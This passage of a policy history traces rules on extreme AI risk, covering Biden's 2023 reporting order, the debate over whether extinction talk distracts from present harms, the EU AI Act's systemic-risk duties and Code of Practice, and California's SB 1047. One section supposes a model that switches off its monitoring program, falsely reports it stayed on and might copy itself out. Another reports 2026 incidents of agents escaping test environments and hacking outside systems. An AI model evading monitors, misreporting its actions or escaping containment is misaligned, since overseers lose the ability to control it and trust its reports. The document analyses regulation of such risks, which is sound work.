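Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster of that size would need a little under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice. The rule let officials know who owned the equipment for a reportable training run, even if nobody had announced one.

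The Secretary had 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to keep the government informed of:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that someone would need in order to run a copy), and how they guarded them;
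- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for these tests within 270 days. Until then, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software attacks and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", the danger Altman had raised with Kennedy.

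That interim rule applied to tests a company "has conducted" but did not require any. A developer that never tested whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. The reporting section also gave the Secretary no power to block a training run or delay a release. If a company had reported that its newest model deceived its overseers, officials would have had to find authority to act outside that section.

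It is hard to establish whether the reporting duty existed because of a fear of extinction. The order's statement of purpose lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and national security. Biden's legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and the reporting section refers to defence and critical infrastructure. But a government worried only about fraud or a hostile state would have little reason to ask about evasion of human control and self-replication. The drafters had evidently taken the argument about loss of control into account, and they addressed it through a legal framework meant for national security.

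The order that created this duty lasted less than fifteen months. Because the duty did not come from a vote of Congress, the next president could remove it without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

### What governments had set up by December

In practice, the autumn led to new bodies and promises concerned with testing. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute so that the government could test models and do safety research itself, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Harris announced an American institute of the same name in her London speech. Bengio, who had signed both the letter and the statement, agreed to lead an international report on the state of the science.

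On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed the testing of new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The list leaves out China, which had joined the main declaration, but includes Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement in May. Testing was easy to agree on partly because a company could support it without accepting that its products might end humanity.

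In Washington, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was holding a series of private forums to educate senators about AI. The 6 December forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guests included Malo Bourgon, by then the head of MIRI, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who considered fears of extinction exaggerated. Such forums do not produce sworn testimony or bills.

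In 2016, White House advisers concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. By the end of 2023, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister had used the word "extinction" in formal speeches, and the Senate majority leader had held a meeting on doomsday scenarios. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to require American developers to report on their largest models, but no official in Washington, London or Brussels had gained a new power to stop one.

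## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics answered the extinction statement on the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other AI risks were "much more urgent". *Nature*'s editors soon urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article written in reply). The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued that such fears help only the leading developers, according to IAPP's *Op-ed*.

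These critics combine three claims. They say that work on extinction crowds out work on harms people already suffer, that the companies giving the warning gain from the rules that result, and that extinction is too unlikely to justify the effort. The claims need separate answers, because a warning can benefit the company that gives it and use up a committee's time, and still be correct.

### Scarce attention

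*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the fullest case that talk of extinction takes attention and resources from present harms. Three of them are academics in Montreal and the fourth is a vice president at Google. They point out that governments "only pass a certain number of laws each year", and that researchers' time and public money are limited too. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, less remains for privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They don't think governments can solve this by making everything a priority, because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, and public discussion concentrates on a few subjects.

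They also expect rules written with superintelligence in mind to work badly for other problems. For example, limiting the public release of AI models might help stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also strengthen the largest companies and make models harder for outsiders to inspect.

If talk of extinction crowded out attention to present harms, some people would be hurt more than others. DAIR's *The real harms of AI systems* lists artists whose work goes into AI systems without consent or payment, and refugees and gig workers who prepare data under exploitative conditions. Unlike the heads of AI companies, few of them can get a meeting with a legislator. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes rich countries on similar grounds, saying their concern with existential risk can mean "minimizing future suffering while remaining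 ignorant of actual suffering".

The usual reply is that nobody has to choose between addressing extinction and addressing present harms. Richards and colleagues concede that people who want to prioritise extinction also want action on more immediate risks. The pause letter of March 2023, for instance, called for audits and liability as well as a halt. At a London protest in early 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, marched with a group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. About 300 people came, including illustrators angry about the use of their work. One organiser, quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, said the two concerns "don't have to be played out against each other".

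Some legal measures address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Testers who examine a model before release can look for racial bias and for help with biological weapons. An office that collects incident reports can learn about chatbots that harm children and systems that evade their operators. Liability gives companies a reason to guard against many kinds of injury. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could make other existential dangers worse, so work on present AI might also reduce the chance of extinction. Richards and colleagues accept one clear case, saying that everyone can probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

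But the overlap is only partial. The reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order depended on computing power. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants needs little of it, so its developer would have had nothing to report. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which reviews AI incidents, warns that rules aimed only at models could neglect harms from how organisations install and supervise AI. For example, a hospital can misuse a model that passed every test. A legislature that regulates only the most capable models therefore leaves many present harms unaddressed.

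### Who gains from the rules

Lazar and colleagues feared that company heads would use the danger of extinction to obtain rules that "further cement their power". They mocked leaders who want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Their fear is close to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

The mechanism is plausible. A licence application costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs a big one. Officials who lack expertise may ask the leading companies what safe practice looks like, and the companies will probably describe what they already do. Altman himself proposed a licensing agency to the Senate.

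The charge of regulatory capture has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Signatories such as Hinton and Bengio did not run leading AI companies. Capture is also a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A licensing agency can keep competitors out, but a right to sue, which Senator Hawley preferred, involves no licences. A threshold set by computing power can place duties on the largest developers and exempt small ones, at least until that much computing becomes cheap. Legislators who fear capture therefore have reason to be careful about who drafts a rule and how it is designed, but not to ignore the risk of extinction.

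Lazar and colleagues argued that if the company heads believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Since they had not, they presumably thought the danger was some way off, and so, the argument went, nearer harms should come first. This is a fair test of sincerity, but a company that fears extinction might keep going because it expects competitors to continue without it, which is a standard reason for wanting a law that binds them all. Bengio, who had no such company to protect, had already called for a pause.

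By October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) had argued in *Expert Comment* that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

### How unlikely extinction has to be

Attention to extinction is a distraction only if it is worth less than what it displaces, which depends largely on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues think extinction from a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI systems currently do none of these. AI systems rely on people for electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people. Before it could do without them, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power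 stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

They compare the opposing view to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. The same reasoning could justify bombing data centres, which hardly any AI researchers want.

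The comparison works only if the probability is tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes such as extinction from human-level AI at 5 percent. That figure is an opinion, not a measured frequency, but a 5 percent chance of death is serious even if the loss is not infinite. Richards and colleagues also observe that society spends relatively little on asteroids. Yet Congress ordered the asteroid survey, even though RAND's figures imply only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a globally devastating impact in any century.

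The argument about automated factories does not apply to people who use AI to make a biological weapon. Richards and colleagues accept that such misuse could kill huge numbers of people, and treat it as a separate and more realistic problem. A law on extinction from AI could still cover misuse.

Checkpoints are useful only if someone is watching for them and has the power to act. The 2016 White House committee listed checkpoints of its own but attached no policy to them. If Richards and colleagues are right, a law requiring companies to report when they reach a checkpoint would be a sensible and inexpensive response. The law would have to mention the danger that makes those reports useful.

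Experts also think some extreme harms could come soon. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so these are not estimates of extinction. Even with practical countermeasures, the estimates stayed above 10 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and for inequality and unemployment. On these estimates, a legislator who cares only about the next five years has reason to work on both.

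### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the crowding-out claim with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI's existential risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

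Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The figure in brackets is the adjusted p-value, which is roughly how often chance alone would produce an effect this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the many comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

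| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harms. Only one result suggests that they distracted people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, but this narrowly missed statistical significance, and the June estimate was slightly positive. Participants in June also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

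This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about competition for lawmakers' limited time, because a respondent can rate two dangers highly, while a committee that spends a morning on one bill cannot spend it on another. The first two experiments also included ranking questions, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their published test on the ratings. They also measured the effect of a single reading, while the critics worry about years of coverage.

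### What moves people to act

Worry does not always lead to action. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The lab tested which of 11 arguments about AI's harms, including surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction, made people willing to act. Environmental damage ranked first, scoring 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, according to the lab's own account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Job losses scored 58, and extinction came last with 14. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear was.

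The lab's funding gives reasons both to trust its results and to doubt them. In its funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use, and many of them would have hoped that extinction would not rank last. But the lab's funders also include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for campaigns against data centres and so has an interest in the message that ranked first.

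*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by people from advocacy and communications organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that those about existential risk did worst. Messages about jobs and children did best, so the two studies agree more about extinction than about what works instead. The issues that most frighten people can be different again. In Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat.

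These results make it hard to believe that talk of extinction draws public support away from other causes. They don't rule out that it crowds out other work in legislatures, where a warning can succeed without popular support. The 2023 statement reached presidents and prime ministers because of who had signed it. When eminent scientists and company heads raise a subject, it may take up officials' time even if few voters will march for it, which is close to what the critics complain of.

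### What legislators do with their time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction. It treats the Zurich experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open its effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

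Studies of headlines and policy texts have not settled whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi cite work on British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. *WHO and artificial intelligence* quotes researchers who found "a remarkable ambivalence" in policy debates and documents between grand stories about AI, including existential risk, and accounts of particular uses. Neither finding shows that one subject displaced another. To show that, someone would have to count hearings, staff time and bills on discrimination or labour before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and compare any change with that in a subject the statement did not touch.

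Most of the individual cases suggest that talk of extinction has not crowded out attention to present harms. In 2023, discussion at the Senate hearing with Altman soon turned from extinction to jobs, and most of Biden's order dealt with present harms. A House of Lords committee adopted the critics' argument, saying that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. In 2026, Seattle's council adopted a moratorium on data centres after residents sent more than 96,000 emails, and the New York State Assembly passed a statewide one.

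## 2021–2026: the European Union and "systemic risk"

### A law that sorted AI by its use

In September 2023, von der Leyen urged the European Parliament to finish the AI Act, which had begun as a product-safety law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and required the makers of those systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. It also required labels for chatbots and deepfakes, but left nearly all other systems alone.

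The proposal regulated an AI system according to its intended purpose, as stated in the instructions and advertising of its provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market). This works for a program that ranks job applicants. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can write a cover letter, fix software and explain how to culture a virus. Its developer would have had few duties under the proposal unless it offered the model for a listed use.

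A list of intended purposes covers neither of the two ways AI is usually said to threaten human extinction. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is not using it as its maker intended, and nobody intends a model to escape human control.

### The bargain of December 2023

Member states had noticed part of the gap before the extinction statement. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council, which represents the EU's governments, agreed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them for a high-risk purpose. Parliament went further in June 2023, voting to impose duties on developers of "foundation models" regardless of how the models were used, including a duty to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

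In November 2023, with the talks between Parliament and Council nearly over, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, that hoped to compete with the American developers. Parliament's negotiators would not accept self-regulation alone.

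The two sides settled on 8 December, after three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, but the heavier duties would apply only to the most powerful models, and developers could show that they complied by following a code of practice, as the three governments wanted. Negotiators spent much of the final session on police use of facial recognition, where Parliament gave up its demand for a full ban. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force that August.

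### What the Act requires

The Act calls the danger from the most powerful models "systemic risk". The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces alongside the duties that depend on it, has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The harm must also be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the model.

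The Act refers to the market because the EU passed it mainly under its power to create a single market. Extinction would clearly be a negative effect on public health, so a company that wanted to avoid addressing it would do better to dispute whether it is "reasonably foreseeable". The company could point out that RAND's researchers had found too little evidence to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. The regulator could answer that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a warning about this risk.

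Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the rules are presumed to cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which gives regulators a quick test. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

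The provider of such a model then has four duties under Article 55, on top of some paperwork that applies to all general-purpose models:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union, including those that stem from the model's development;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
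- to protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

These duties do not mention weapons or loss of control, but both appear in the European Commission's Recital 110, a long list of possible systemic risks. The list includes lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase is also in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had joined five weeks before the December deal. Some of the worry behind the extinction statement therefore reached the Act. The recital also covers bias, disinformation and privacy. The largest harm it describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

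| Text | What it contains | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Definition of systemic risk | Binding; sets the scope of the duties |
| Article 51 | Presumption at 10^25 operations | Binding, but a provider can contest it |
| Article 55 | Testing, mitigation, incident reports, security | Binding, with fines |
| Recital 110 | Weapons, loss of control, self-replication, bias | Creates no duty; helps courts interpret the articles |
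| Code of Practice (2025) | Detailed method for meeting Article 55 | Voluntary; one way to show compliance |

The Act therefore places enforceable duties on developers partly because of the risk of losing control of AI, but its drafters did not record extinction as a reason. One recital describes harm only up to the scale of a city, but this does not limit the articles, because the list of risks is expressly open and the definition of systemic risk has no upper bound.

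### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is required or how much risk is acceptable. The Commission appointed independent experts to work this out with companies, researchers and campaigners, and published the result in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Marietje Schaake, who as a member of Parliament in 2016 had proposed deleting the sentence about the survival of the species.

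Companies that sign the Code must look for many kinds of systemic risk and must always assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

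A situation can meet this definition without anyone dying, because the test is whether people have lost an ability. California and New York, by contrast, later set thresholds in deaths and dollars of damage. A test that doesn't depend on deaths suits a danger like extinction, since counting deaths would come too late to be useful. The Code does not list extinction among the four risks, but it tells companies to consider whether a harm would be "permanently irreversible".

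The first draft, from November 2024, had six required risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. In the final version, the automation of AI research is listed as a possible cause of loss of control, and discrimination is only one of many examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks. This gives some support, though only a little, to critics who fear that extreme dangers crowd out present harms, since the Act deals with discrimination mainly through its high-risk rules.

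Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to certain rules. In a written framework, which it must show to the AI Office, it divides each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company then explains why staying within its chosen limits makes the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not develop, release or use the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

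This is stricter than President Biden's order, which only required companies to report the results of tests they had chosen to run. It is weaker than a nuclear licence, because a signatory only has to meet its own criteria and send the regulator its reasons. A company with loose criteria could approve a dangerous model in good faith, and the AI Office would then have to show that the criteria were inadequate.

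By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the duties in Article 55, and must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

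### A model that evades its monitor

Suppose a company has signed the Code and trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Before release, the company's testers give the model a long programming task on a computer where another program records its actions. In some runs, the model switches that program off, then reports that it was on throughout.

The company must assess the risk of loss of control whatever its tests find. This result is directly relevant to that assessment because the Code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of systemic risk. The company must write scenarios of how this ability could lead to harm. For example, the model might switch off monitoring while working on the company's own software, then copy itself to an outside computer. The Code also calls for protection against this, since its definition of "insider threats" includes AI models as well as disgruntled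 employees.

Next the company has to find out how often the behaviour occurs and how bad the consequences could be. Its methods must be at least state of the art, and its testers must try to draw out the model's full ability. This is the hardest step, because a model that detects a test may behave well only until it ends. The company must then estimate probability and severity, but can do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high".

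The company compares the result with the tiers in its framework. The framework might, for example, put a model in the third tier if it evades monitoring without being told to, and allow release from that tier only with a second monitor that the model cannot reach. The company must then hold the model back, build the second monitor and assess the risk again. If the new monitor catches the behaviour with enough margin, the company may release the model. It must send the AI Office a report containing its reasons, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

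The duty to report serious incidents probably does not apply yet, because switching off a recorder in a closed test has harmed nobody. It would more naturally count as a near miss, which may oblige the company to review its framework. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside computer, the company would have five days under the Code to make a first report.

If the AI Office is not satisfied, it can ask for documents. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on these models, can trigger an evaluation.

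The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest powers. The Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, on the sole condition that the step be "necessary and appropriate". That condition is oddly looser than the one for safeguards, but a court would still expect solid evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

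All the measures in that last group concern the market. They suit a model that helps the public make weapons, since withdrawing it takes that help away from most people. They are less suited to loss of control, because the company in this example could comply with a Commission demand to keep its model off the European market while still running it on the company's own computers, where the model first switched the recorder off.

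### The first test of the rules

Events in the summer of 2026 resembled the example. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

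The Commission's power to enforce Article 55 began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the scientific panel at a meeting on 9 October that the office had used the first requests to ask companies whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission had called the special meeting to discuss incidents of loss of control and AI that improves itself.

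Lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened, because both incidents occurred during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exclusion means that Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from development, and that requirement would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Code follows the wider reading and has its signatories assess risk throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

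The dispute matters more for extinction than for most harms. A biased model injures people once someone uses it on them, so rules that begin at release will apply before most of the damage occurs. But a model that can escape control may do so as soon as its developer runs it, before release. If the literal reading is right, the EU's duties begin after such a model becomes dangerous.

The reporting duty has a similar weakness. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

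Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these might open that month or in January. Its sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case.

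### Whether so broad a law can deal with extreme risk

Most of the Act's 113 articles cover subjects such as hiring software, product safety and labels, so it may do little about extreme risk, and companies may be able to comply by producing documents. The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). They have to judge the work of companies that employ far more specialists.

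The Commission replies that it has the powers and will use them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that companies should get their advanced models under control, and that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Virkkunen had argued in June that the Act is technology-neutral and already covers AI agents (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026).

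The timetable supports the Commission's position. After complaints from industry, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as education, biometrics and migration until December 2027, and those for AI inside physical products until August 2028 (both dates are from Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). The rules on systemic risk are already in force, more than a year before most of the rules on high-risk uses apply, so a European regulator can now demand access to a model that might escape control.

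The Act's chapter on powerful models works independently of its risk tiers, so the law's breadth is a poor reason to dismiss it. The better criticisms concern the chapter itself. Companies set their own limits, the power to remove a model covers only its removal from the market, and the duties may not apply before a model is released. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that built a dangerous system for its armed forces would have no obligations to the AI Office.

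## 2024–2025: California and New York define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

The first detailed US legislation on extreme risks from AI was a California bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. He told the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) that the idea came from dinners he held in early 2023 with AI researchers and start-up founders. The bill does not mention extinction, although one of its three outside sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit that published the extinction statement.

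### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill's duties depended on the term "critical harm". The amended text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists four kinds of harm that a model might cause or "materially enable":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
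- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The third item partly covers extinction through loss of control. A model cannot be guilty of a crime, so the drafters referred to the crime a person would have committed by doing the same thing. They put no number on "mass casualties".

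The bill would have applied only to the largest models. At first, it would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order, and more than $100 million in computing costs. It would also have covered some expensive modifications of such models. No existing model met these conditions in August 2024, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who did a podcast interview with Nathan Calvin, an Action Fund lawyer who helped shape the bill. A company could not have avoided the rules by leaving the state, because they would have applied to anyone doing business in California.

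Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. This ban would have covered models that never left the company, which the EU's rules may not cover. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

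The shutdown rule, which critics called a "kill switch", required a developer to be able to halt training and stop every copy of the model under its control. Programmers who share models freely feared they could not comply, so Wiener amended the bill to make clear that the duty ended once a copy left the developer's possession. The change was fair to them, but the duty would not have covered a model that had copied itself to someone else's computer. Another rule partly filled this gap by requiring companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's models.

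Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The injunction would have been the most useful remedy against extinction, because a court can grant one before any harm occurs.

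### Supporters, opponents and amendments

Legislators weakened the bill as it advanced. An early version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, let developers certify a model as safe only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By June the standard was "reasonable assurance", and in August it became "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law. The August amendments also dropped a planned state office for frontier models and left enforcement to the attorney general (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

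Anthropic had proposed a larger change, under which the state would not enforce safety rules before harm occurred. Instead, a developer would share liability if its model caused a catastrophe and a substandard safety plan had contributed. The Nation (2024) reported that Anthropic called this a "deterrence model" and that Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. His reluctance was justified in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The amended bill adopted some of Anthropic's proposals but kept injunctions.

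Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and one of the country's largest unions supported SB 1047, as did 77 percent of Californians in one poll. Opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google, OpenAI and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Fortune (2024) reported that Pelosi sided with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who wrote that the bill "will harm our budding AI ecosystem", especially smaller developers.

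In 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. SB 1047 required no licence, and OpenAI still opposed it. This counts somewhat against the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to obtain rules that protect them, although a company could oppose one rule and welcome another.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the bill's shutdown rule, the range of developers it covered and the meaning of perjury among the points that opponents had misdescribed. Some opponents claimed that the bill would send start-up founders to prison. Calvin replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that the latest amendments had removed the penalty anyway. He thought many opponents cared less about the details than about stopping a first step towards stricter laws. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, wrote that the bill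 "does remarkably little" given the ferocity of the debate.

The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

### Why the bill does not mention extinction

Other people described SB 1047 as a response to extinction risk. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The analysis repeats those words when it calls the bill a strong framework for oversight. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a sympathetic account, describes the bill's purpose as reducing "the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophes".

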